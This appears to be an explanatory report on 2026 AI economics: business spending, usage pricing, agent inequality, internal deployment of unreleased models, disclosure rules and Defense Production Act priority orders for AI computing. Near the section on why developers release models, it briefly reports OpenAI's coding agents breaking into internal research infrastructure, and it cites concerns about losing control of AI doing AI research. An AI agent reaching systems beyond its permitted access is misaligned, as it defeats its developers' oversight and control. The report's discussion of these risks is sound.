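Ramp ranks these firms by spending per employee rather than by size. A ten-person start-up at the top rate would spend $102,000 a month, while a company with a thousand employees at the median rate would spend about $16,000. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, says the top 1% are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A firm's line of business and its investors seem to matter more than its number of employees.

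Kharazian also finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. 许, in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, cites a much lower estimate from the research firm YipitData, that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. The two estimates use different samples, so the exact share is uncertain, but both are very high.

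Access is somewhat less exclusive than this concentration suggests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports that two customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, account for close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Both sell programming tools to others, so a small software company that uses Claude through Cursor appears in Anthropic's accounts as part of one very large customer.

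Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that 50.4% of its customers paid for AI, whereas a government survey found that only 18.9% of businesses used it. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are keener on technology than most businesses. If the government's figure is closer to the truth, the median American business spent nothing on AI at the time.

Surveys that reach bigger organisations find far higher rates of AI use. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI for at least one purpose, but 36% of respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and some of the reported use could be very light.

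### What happened when firms began paying by use

Flat fees had made heavy use a bargain. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could provide usage worth as much as $14,000 at API prices. Some companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible and ranked employees on leaderboards.

Suppliers then began charging businesses for what they used. GitHub changed the billing for Copilot, which millions of developers use, and Anthropic began charging by the token for autonomous agents. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) describes Copilot users' shock at seeing the true cost of heavy use for the first time.

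Uber, the best-known case, spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, as Angelo reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (2026). It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison (2026) calculates that an engineer using two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay of Uber's American software engineers.

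Other large firms also tried to limit AI spending. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* cites leaked messages in which companies including Amazon, Adobe and Atlassian pleaded with staff to choose weaker models. At least one company's AI bill had tripled to more than $15 million a month. By November Apple had limited spending per employee, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Ration Premium AI as Company Budgets Hold* (2026).

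Apple can afford a lot of AI. The companies that rationed it did so because they doubted that the extra use was worth the money. Their employees now have quotas much like those of individual subscribers, but set by their employer. Despite the limits, spending per employee across the heaviest-spending companies reached a new high in October, after falling by almost 10% in August.

Usage-based pricing may be harder on small firms. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* finds that the biggest spenders' costs jump by 50% or more in about one month in four. A large company can absorb such a jump more easily than a small firm that needs the same money for payroll.

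### A thousand agents against ten

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that such differences in spending could matter more than earlier gaps in access to technology. They focus on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps on someone's behalf. They consider whether a firm can use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many the firm can run.

These advantages can build on each other because agents do more than speed up their owner's work. A firm with a thousand agents has something like an extra workforce and can pursue a thousand approaches at once. Its agents may also bargain with another firm's agents, and the firm with better agents can get a better price at the other's expense. A dominant firm can use its private data to improve its agents, attract more customers with the improved service, and collect more data from those customers.

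Suppose two firms rent identical agents for an eight-hour day at $3 an hour each. The large firm runs 1,000 and pays $24,000, and the small firm runs ten and pays $240. If each agent makes one independent attempt at a problem, with chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises with *n*.

| Work | 1,000 agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
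| Customer requests, 50 per agent | 50,000 answered | 500 answered |
| Easy problem, *p* = 1/2 | Almost certain success | 99.9% chance |
| Hard problem, *p* = 1/1,000 | 63% chance | 1% chance |

The large firm answers a hundred times as many customer requests as the small firm, but both pay the same amount per request. A small firm with 500 customers a day needs no more agents. On the easy problem, the other 990 agents are almost entirely wasted.

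The hard problem, by contrast, favors the large firm, especially if the first firm to solve it takes the whole reward. If both firms try again every day until one succeeds, the large firm solves it first about 99 times out of 100. Patents work roughly this way, as does finding a mispriced share before anyone else. A local accountancy practice doesn't, because each client needs one competent set of accounts and gains nothing from a thousand attempts at it.

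The example assumes that every agent tries something different. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which similar agents increasingly repeated each other's work. If the large firm's 1,000 agents tried only 50 distinct approaches, its chance of solving the hard problem in a day would fall from 63% to about 5%. A small firm that mixes different models and tools could close some of the gap.

Few businesses seem to run a thousand agents unattended yet. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Unattended agents could run as easily on Sundays as on other days. For now, the number of agents a firm can use well probably depends on how many employees can supervise them.

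A high running cost would favour the large firm even more. At $300 an hour, the price of the costly copy in the earlier example, even ten agents would cost the small firm $24,000 a day. The large firm would pay $2.4 million, which would make sense only if the prize were very valuable.

Sharp and colleagues don't think this outcome is inevitable. Cheap agents could let a start-up do work that once needed a large staff, and consumers could use their own agents to compare prices and negotiate. They acknowledge that most of these effects are still unmeasured, so their paper is better as an account of how inequality could grow than as evidence that it has.

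### Cheaper models and Chinese models

Many businesses that could buy the strongest model choose something cheaper. In the month after Fable 5 returned to the market, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending on those tokens. The sample leaned towards technology firms, so other businesses probably used Fable 5 even less. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much, made up 25% of the tokens the same businesses bought from OpenAI.

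Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-priced models provide 90% of the capability of the best ones at a sixth of the cost. That figure can mislead, since the missing tenth may include the only tasks a buyer cares about. Even so, Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, describes companies that now give staff a mid-priced model unless they ask for a different one. Together with price cuts, this lowered the average price businesses paid from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September.

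The strongest models still take most of the money. They accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before.

Chinese open-weight models offer a larger saving. In *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, Tunguz cites a test by Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. Harvey gave Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model, extra training on legal work and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus on 100 tasks. Kimi fully passed 15 tasks at a total cost of $84, and Opus passed 14 at a total cost of $954. The one-task difference is too small to matter, but each pass cost $5.60 with Kimi and $68 with Opus. Both models failed most of the tasks, so paying a lawyer to check the work could easily cost more than running either model.

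On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs considered this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would deny contractors a cheap option, and they might have to pay several times as much for an American model.

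Ramp's data suggest that few businesses so far use open models directly. Only 3.6% of businesses in Ramp's sample paid for the platforms that supply them, and some of those may have used only closed models there. However, this measure doesn't count firms that download a model and run it on their own hardware. It also doesn't count Cursor's customers, who may be using a Chinese model without buying one, because Cursor built its Composer model on Kimi K2.5. Cursor did this even though it is one of Anthropic's two largest customers.

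### Which firms gain first

A simple calculation shows when the strongest model is worth its price:

value of one success at which the strongest model pays = extra cost per task ÷ extra chance of success

In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5 cost about $2.42 more per task than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Fable 5 succeeds on one more task in every hundred, each additional success costs about $242.

The more expensive model is poor value for routine correspondence. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude. If each email cost as much as one of those test tasks, choosing the more expensive model would add $290,000 a day, though an email would probably cost much less. Businesses with this kind of work gain most from cheap models, and most of their competitors can buy the same ones.

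In chip design, trading and drug discovery, a good answer is worth far more than $242. The three fields differ in how soon a firm can tell whether an answer is good.

Chip designers can test many designs in simulation before anyone manufactures a chip. Traders can test an idea on past prices and then on the market within days, though many ideas that fit past prices fail afterwards. A trading advantage could also disappear as soon as rivals buy the same model. A drug company may have the most to gain, but it needs laboratory work and years of clinical trials before it can sell a new drug. Better AI may quickly give it better drug candidates, but they would not bring in revenue for a long time.

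Software companies have probably benefited before any of these. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the business AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Programmers can test much of the output immediately, and their salaries are high enough to make a large AI bill look reasonable. Customer service's share was growing fastest, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Kharazian expects it to rely on cheaper and faster models.

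Software companies would probably be the first to benefit from a costly human-level AI, followed by chip designers and trading firms. A bank might use the strongest model on its trading desk and a cheap one for email.

### Profit and output

A company can spend heavily on AI without profiting from it. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said of the connection between the company's rising use of Claude Code and better features for its customers, "That link is not there yet." Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said that across business in general, higher revenue, better profits and real savings from AI were not yet visible at scale. *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (Moore, 2026) reports that only technology companies were benefiting so far. Many of those companies sell AI or the computing power behind it, so their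 gains may come from supplying AI rather than using it.

Sharp and colleagues cite several studies of individual workers in which AI tools made less experienced staff more productive. This could narrow the gap between firms if weaker ones employ more such staff, though it may not hold once agents do whole jobs with little human help.

Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs studied more than 21,000 American firms and found that those adopting AI increased employment by 10% (Kharazian, 2026, *Does AI eliminate jobs?*). But a start-up can hire with money it has just raised, long before it makes a profit.

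None of these findings isolates the advantage of having the strongest model. Measuring this would require comparing the profits or output of similar firms, some with the best model and some with a mid-priced one, but Ramp records only what firms pay. Trading firms could probably measure the difference soonest because they see their results every day, but they also have the most to lose by publishing it.

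## Models that developers use themselves before anyone else

An AI developer can use any model it has built, including models it does not sell to outside customers such as trading firms. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, and in November, Anthropic published results in cryptography from unreleased Claude models. Customers could not have bought access to these models at any price. A developer's use of a model for its own work is called internal deployment, whether or not outsiders can use the same model.

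### Selling an hour or using it

A developer can sell an hour of accelerator time to customers or spend it on its own work. The chip costs roughly the same either way, so a developer that cared only about money would keep the hour when:

value of its own work in that hour > revenue from selling that hour

The value a developer gets from using its own model includes future income, such as the profit from a better product next year, so AI that speeds up AI research could be worth a great deal. The revenue the developer gives up by not selling that computing time depends on whether customers want to buy it. A chip that would otherwise sit idle earns nothing, so almost any internal use of it is worthwhile.

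A costly model ties up many chips at once, so the condition for running one copy in-house becomes:

value of an hour of the copy's work > accelerators per copy × revenue per accelerator-hour

Suppose a developer can earn $6 an hour from each accelerator by selling its ordinary, cheaper model.

| Model and market | Accelerators per copy | Revenue per accelerator-hour | An hour of internal work must be worth more than |
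|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to run | 1 | $6 | $6 |
| Costly to run | 100 | $6 | $600 |
| Costly to run, and a shortage has doubled prices | 100 | $12 | $1,200 |

A high running cost makes both internal use and sales harder to justify. The developer would rather sell its ordinary model than run the costly one for less than $600 an hour, the price of five of Ord's engineers. Few customers have work worth that much, but the developer's own researchers might, if the model could save them months on a product. A costly model could therefore stay in-house even if nobody decided to hide it.

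Researchers can lose chips in a shortage too. If the price of the ordinary model doubles, the cost of internal use rises from $600 to $1,200 an hour, and researchers whose work is worth $1,000 an hour should give up their copy. But this assumes that the developer raises its prices, and in September 2026 OpenAI closed sign-ups to its $200 plan instead. When a developer keeps prices steady and turns customers away, internal use still seems to cost only $600 an hour, so the researchers keep their chips and the whole shortage falls on customers.

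### How developers divide their computing

OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have spent more on building models than on running them for customers, at least in the years with available estimates. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2024 cost $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. For Anthropic in 2025, it estimates $4.1 billion for research and development and about $2.7 billion for inference. Inference was about 31% of OpenAI's total and 40% of Anthropic's.

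Only a small part of development spending pays for the final training run of a released model. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. A frontier company has many plausible ideas to try and must spend heavily to find out which ones work.

Developers can't always move chips from customers to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not have enough control over the computing capacity these services use to reassign it.

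These estimates don't separate out the staff's everyday use of AI agents, which has grown very quickly. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users were each using more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. Ramp's top 1% of businesses spent $10,200 per employee in a month. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the researchers' usage at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Doubling every month would multiply usage by about 4,000 in a year, so it can't continue for long.

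Those prices probably overstate what OpenAI pays for the chips, but they are a reasonable guide to the revenue it gives up when customers are waiting, as they were in September. OpenAI closed the $200 plan to new subscribers on September 10, four days after it published its account of internal use.

OpenAI evidently thinks using AI for its own research is worth the cost. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

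Published dates give only the minimum time that developers use a model before releasing it. Anthropic had drafted its announcement of Mythos by 26 March 2026, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's staff were at least ten weeks ahead of the public, and probably more, since the model must have existed before the draft. For Astra, OpenAI's safety delay alone lasted several weeks.

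### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if someone places *n* points on a flat surface. Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully rescaled grid does slightly better:

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), where *C* is a constant

The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only a little faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most mathematicians agreed.

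OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had proved them wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With a million points, the factor *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2, but it grows without limit as *n* increases. The full answer is still unknown, since the best known upper limit is proportional to *n*^(4/3).

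The older construction uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and produce many more pairs of points at distance one. It then used results from algebraic number theory to show that these systems exist. Number theorists knew those results well but had not expected them to matter for this problem.

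OpenAI was testing the model, a general-purpose one, on a collection of Erdős's problems. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of inference compute. It did not say how much the original proof cost to produce, so it is unclear whether a university could have afforded the same attempt.

A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result. Access to the model itself would have let them try it on their own problems.

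The wait for comparable ability may have been about fifteen weeks, the time from the announcement to the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. This assumes that Astra was at least as good at mathematics as the May model. Testing Astra on the same problem would not confirm this, because Astra might have learned the published proof during training.

OpenAI gained prestige from the result but few other obvious benefits, because anyone could read the proof and this kind of geometry has no immediate commercial use. OpenAI also kept the chance to try the same model on other problems before anyone else, which was more valuable.

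### Lattice cryptography

Anthropic's November results concerned a subject with much more practical importance. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so the United States has adopted replacements, including the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Their security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption more efficient but also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

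Anthropic's researchers used unreleased Claude models to find a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as *n*^O(log *n*) for a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*. Enlarging the components therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

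The standards are safe from this attack for now. They keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the improvement hardly applies to them. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks are much faster. The review group still expects somebody to improve the new attack. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that three other papers Anthropic published at the same time strengthened confidence in a slower alternative to the two standards.

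Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on the 30th. Two weeks' notice of an impractical attack gave nobody much of an advantage. The models behind the work were still unreleased when the papers came out, although the vetted organisations with access to Mythos 5.2 may have had something close.

The review group did not report how much computing the work took. It asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. Failed attempts are useful evidence because a cipher that survives a million dollars' worth of attacks by a strong model deserves more trust than one attacked for only an afternoon.

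*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an earlier case, in which the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that experts had studied for more than two years. The model found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices, according to The Decoder, and the researcher in charge was not a specialist in lattices. The same number of tokens would cost $32,000 at the price of Mythos 5.2. Many universities could afford that, but they would still have to pass Anthropic's vetting to use the model directly.

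Anthropic also gave advance copies of the July findings to government and industry partners, as The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious discoveries. They said that in recent months their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, again while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

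Secrecy is sensible when publication would help attackers. It also means that two companies and one government know which protections are weakest, while everyone else has only general advice to replace them. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. They would withhold the details even if they had more chips, so this restriction is unrelated to running costs. Because both companies found weaknesses independently, a third could probably do so too.

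### Why developers don't keep everything

Developers have large bills to pay. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in all of 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

A rich developer could still hold a model back for some time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic published before selling shares, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in computing commitments. Without any customers, the $131 billion would cover more than three years of computing at the third-quarter rate, or about fifteen months if spending kept growing fourfold a year. Anthropic can therefore afford to keep one model to itself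 for a few months, but it could not stop selling AI for long.

Competition also makes a withheld model less valuable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. Rival developers may be even closer. If a company waits half a year to sell a model, customers may already be able to get something similar for much less.

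But competition is also a reason to use a model internally. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's document as a plan to have AI build better AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer that believes this will accept lower sales today for faster research. The present arrangement, in which the company sells one model while its staff use the next, is probably the most stable.

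Another reason to release a model is that outsiders can then test it. A developer may not notice its own model's faults, and internal use can itself be dangerous. The News International reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's coding agents broke into the company's internal research infrastructure. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. Outside mathematicians and cryptographers could check the results in the two cases above, but a proof is unusually easy to check without access to the model that wrote it, and checking it does not reveal whether the model would also break into a computer.

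### What outsiders can find out

A developer can use large amounts of inference to train its next model, so its best systems may improve long before it has anything to sell. Ord argues that this could happen without anyone outside the company knowing. Politicians and the public could not try the new systems and would have less reason to prepare for them, so their eventual release would be more of a shock. Governments also could not tell whether progress was fast enough to need emergency measures. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

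The events of 2026 support part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed results from their unreleased models, but chose what to announce and when. The public learned of the weaknesses in internet cryptography months after the first discoveries.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published by Apollo Research in 2025, is about internal deployment. Apollo expected developers to use the most advanced systems internally first, and found almost no governance of that use. It was most concerned that a company might lose control of an AI system working on AI research, or that a few insiders might gain great power unnoticed.

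The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Heavy inference during training counts towards that total. But Ord points out that the Act requires oversight of these models only once a developer places them on the EU market, so a model that stays inside an American company can escape oversight.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own use of their models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A company doesn't have to publish its report on a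 particular model until it releases that model, so state officials may learn of a risk before the public knows about the model.

Thresholds based on training also miss some of what a developer can do with a model. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below both limits, that might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes testing models for dangerous abilities at the largest amount of inference their developers allow. For internal use, that would have to be the most a company's own staff can use, which may be far more than any customer can buy. OpenAI's demonstration version of o3, for example, never went on sale.

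Developers can leave things out of their own reports, a weakness Amodei has acknowledged. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as saying of Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei's remedy is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as an employee has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes making them a legal requirement. Unlike customers, they could see an unreleased model at work.

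Amodei also wants the law to make developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve future models. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted only 14. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Over six more generations of models, the waits would total just 84 days. Anthropic's promise also covers only research aimed at making AI more capable, so its staff could still use a new model for cryptography on the first day.

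## The Defense Production Act and government claims on AI capacity

An American AI developer can choose how to divide its chips between its own researchers and its customers, but the government can override that choice. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president put certain orders ahead of others. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in a dispute over what the military could do with Claude, which did not involve a chip shortage. But the Act is mainly a tool for shortages, and it could give the government first claim on a costly human-level AI.

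### Contracts, ratings, allocation and seizure

Governments usually get computing power by paying for it. An agency can sign a contract that reserves capacity for a year or more, as large companies do, and no existing customer loses service. But the agency has to know early what it will need, and it pays for chips that may sit idle. If it waits until the capacity is in use, it needs stronger legal authority to get it.

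| Method | What the supplier must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for reserved capacity | Deliver what it agreed to sell | The government must plan and pay ahead |
| Priority rating | Fill a government order before other orders | Applies to a particular order, at the normal price |
| Allocation order | Divide its output as the government directs | Largely untested since the Korean War |
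| Taking | Hand over the property | Needs legal authority and just compensation |

An allocation order can require a supplier to reserve capacity for future government orders, forbid it to serve certain uses, or cap the amount that goes to any one use. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026). Before a president can control the general civilian supply of a material, the Act requires findings that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that there is no other way to meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

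Seizing a data centre would be much harder. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, President Truman tried to take over the steel mills without clear authority from Congress, and the Supreme Court stopped him. A 1948 conscription law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but it covers "articles or materials", a phrase that fits computing services poorly.

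The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation for any taking. During the Second World War the army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government owed the owner something for the lost customers as well as rent for the plant. Compensation for taking an AI company's capacity could be large if its customers left, and they could leave much faster than a laundry's customers.

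### How a rated order works

A rated order is a purchase order with a priority rating. Commerce Department regulations also require it to have a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count), an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier has to follow the regulations. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for routine military supplies.

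Most rated orders under the Defense Production Act have a DO rating, which puts them ahead of all unrated orders. The Defense Department keeps the DX rating for a short list of its most urgent programmes, and orders with that rating go ahead of DO orders too.

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though in some emergencies the government can demand an answer within hours. A supplier that accepts must reschedule its other work as needed to meet the delivery date. It must also put the same rating on its own orders for whatever it needs to fill the order. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company could therefore send that company a rated order, and the company would have to displace other customers to fill it.

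A supplier can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. This makes a rating especially valuable when suppliers keep prices steady during a shortage and turn customers away, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

A supplier can't refuse a rated order because it is fully booked with unrated work. If it can't meet the date even after displacing other customers, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. According to Rozenshtein, it may refuse if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. The regulation also lets a supplier refuse to sell an item that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. On a plain reading, that could protect an unreleased model such as the one that solved the unit distance problem. But all these grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce",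 so the department can overrule them.

Wilfully breaking the Act's rules can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

Displaced customers generally can't recover their losses from the supplier. Under the Act, anyone who complies with an order is protected from claims for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered about 90 airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because military work took priority. Eastern sued, and a jury awarded it roughly $25 million. In 1976 an appeals court overturned the verdict and ruled that the protection could extend to informal government requests for priority. An AI company could therefore have a defence even if an official had only asked for priority by telephone.

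The Act covers "materials, services, and facilities", which almost certainly includes cloud computing. Rozenshtein reports that agencies regularly use priority ratings to buy software and IT services, and considers it well established that the government can get an existing AI service ahead of other customers. It would get the same product as those customers.

### Is the Act in force?

The Defense Production Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December. Congress has been renewing it for a few months at a time. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) and Taxpayers for Common Sense. A stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date to 11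 December. The president signed the bill on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

That sentence changed only the expiry date, so Title I, which covers priorities and allocations, works as it did before. The protection from lawsuits does not expire. If the rest of the act lapses again, the military can still place some priority orders under the 1948 conscription law, but civilian agencies would lose most of their authority.

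H.R. 7688, a longer renewal now before Congress, would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I to dealing with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. At present, the president needs only to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

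### What vaccine orders did to other buyers

Both the Trump and Biden administrations used priority ratings to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Vaccine makers needed glass vials, filters, sterile plastic bags and time on vial-filling lines, all of which companies making other medicines also needed.

One of those companies was Horizon Therapeutics. Its drug Tepezza was the first approved treatment in the United States for thyroid eye disease, which can make the eyes bulge and sometimes threatens sight. Catalent, the contractor that filled Tepezza vials, was also filling vials for Covid vaccines. In December 2020 Horizon announced that rated vaccine orders had taken production slots already promised to Tepezza, and that supplies would run short. Some patients had to stop partway through their treatment, a course of eight infusions given three weeks apart. Horizon had almost no Tepezza to sell in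 the first quarter of 2021, and supplies resumed only in April, after regulators allowed larger batches.

Horizon had a signed contract, money and a drug that nobody else made, but it lost its slots to vaccines because the Act doesn't require anyone to compare the value of the two uses before reassigning slots. Putting vaccines first was very probably still right when Covid was killing thousands of Americans a day.

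Foreign buyers had even less recourse. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Biden to lift an "embargo" on raw materials. American officials correctly replied that there was no export ban, but American manufacturers with rated orders were ahead of the Serum Institute in the queue, and for some supplies the wait was so long that the lack of a ban made little difference. Later that month the United States gave up some of its orders so that the filters could go to India. In June it removed the ratings from three vaccines that it wasn't yet using.

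### A rated order for 30% of a full provider

Suppose an AI provider has a million accelerators, all in use, and earns $6 an hour from each one it rents out. Business contracts take up 50% of its capacity, subscribers 30% and its own research 20%. The Pentagon sends a DO order for 30% of the capacity for 90 days.

The provider can't refuse on the ground that it is full. It also can't raise the price, so the Pentagon pays about $3.9 billion for 300,000 accelerators. The regulation doesn't specify which users must make room, which leaves the provider several choices:

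| Share of capacity | Before | Everyone cut equally | Research cut first | Subscribers cut first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Business contracts | 50% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Subscribers | 30% | 21% | 20% | 0% |
| Own research | 20% | 14% | 0% | 20% |

Cutting research first would disturb the fewest customers and bring in the most money now, because chips used for research earn no revenue. But a developer racing its rivals may be unwilling to stop research for three months. It would probably prefer to cut service to subscribers, who pay a flat fee and may bring in little revenue for the capacity they use. The protection from lawsuits covers only what results from complying with the order, so a provider that cut its customers' capacity by 40% and gave the chips the order didn't require to its researchers could still face claims.

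If another agency then sent a DO order for 80%, the provider would have to reject it, because filling it would interfere with the Pentagon order it had already accepted. A DX order for 80% would take priority over the Pentagon's, leaving 20% for the Pentagon and nothing for everyone else.

The effect on access would be severe if the model were costly to run. At 100 accelerators per copy, the provider can run 10,000 copies, and the first order takes 3,000 of them, or 30%. If each copy needed only one accelerator, 3,000 copies would take up 0.3% of the provider's capacity, and other users would hardly be affected.

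### The Pentagon and Anthropic

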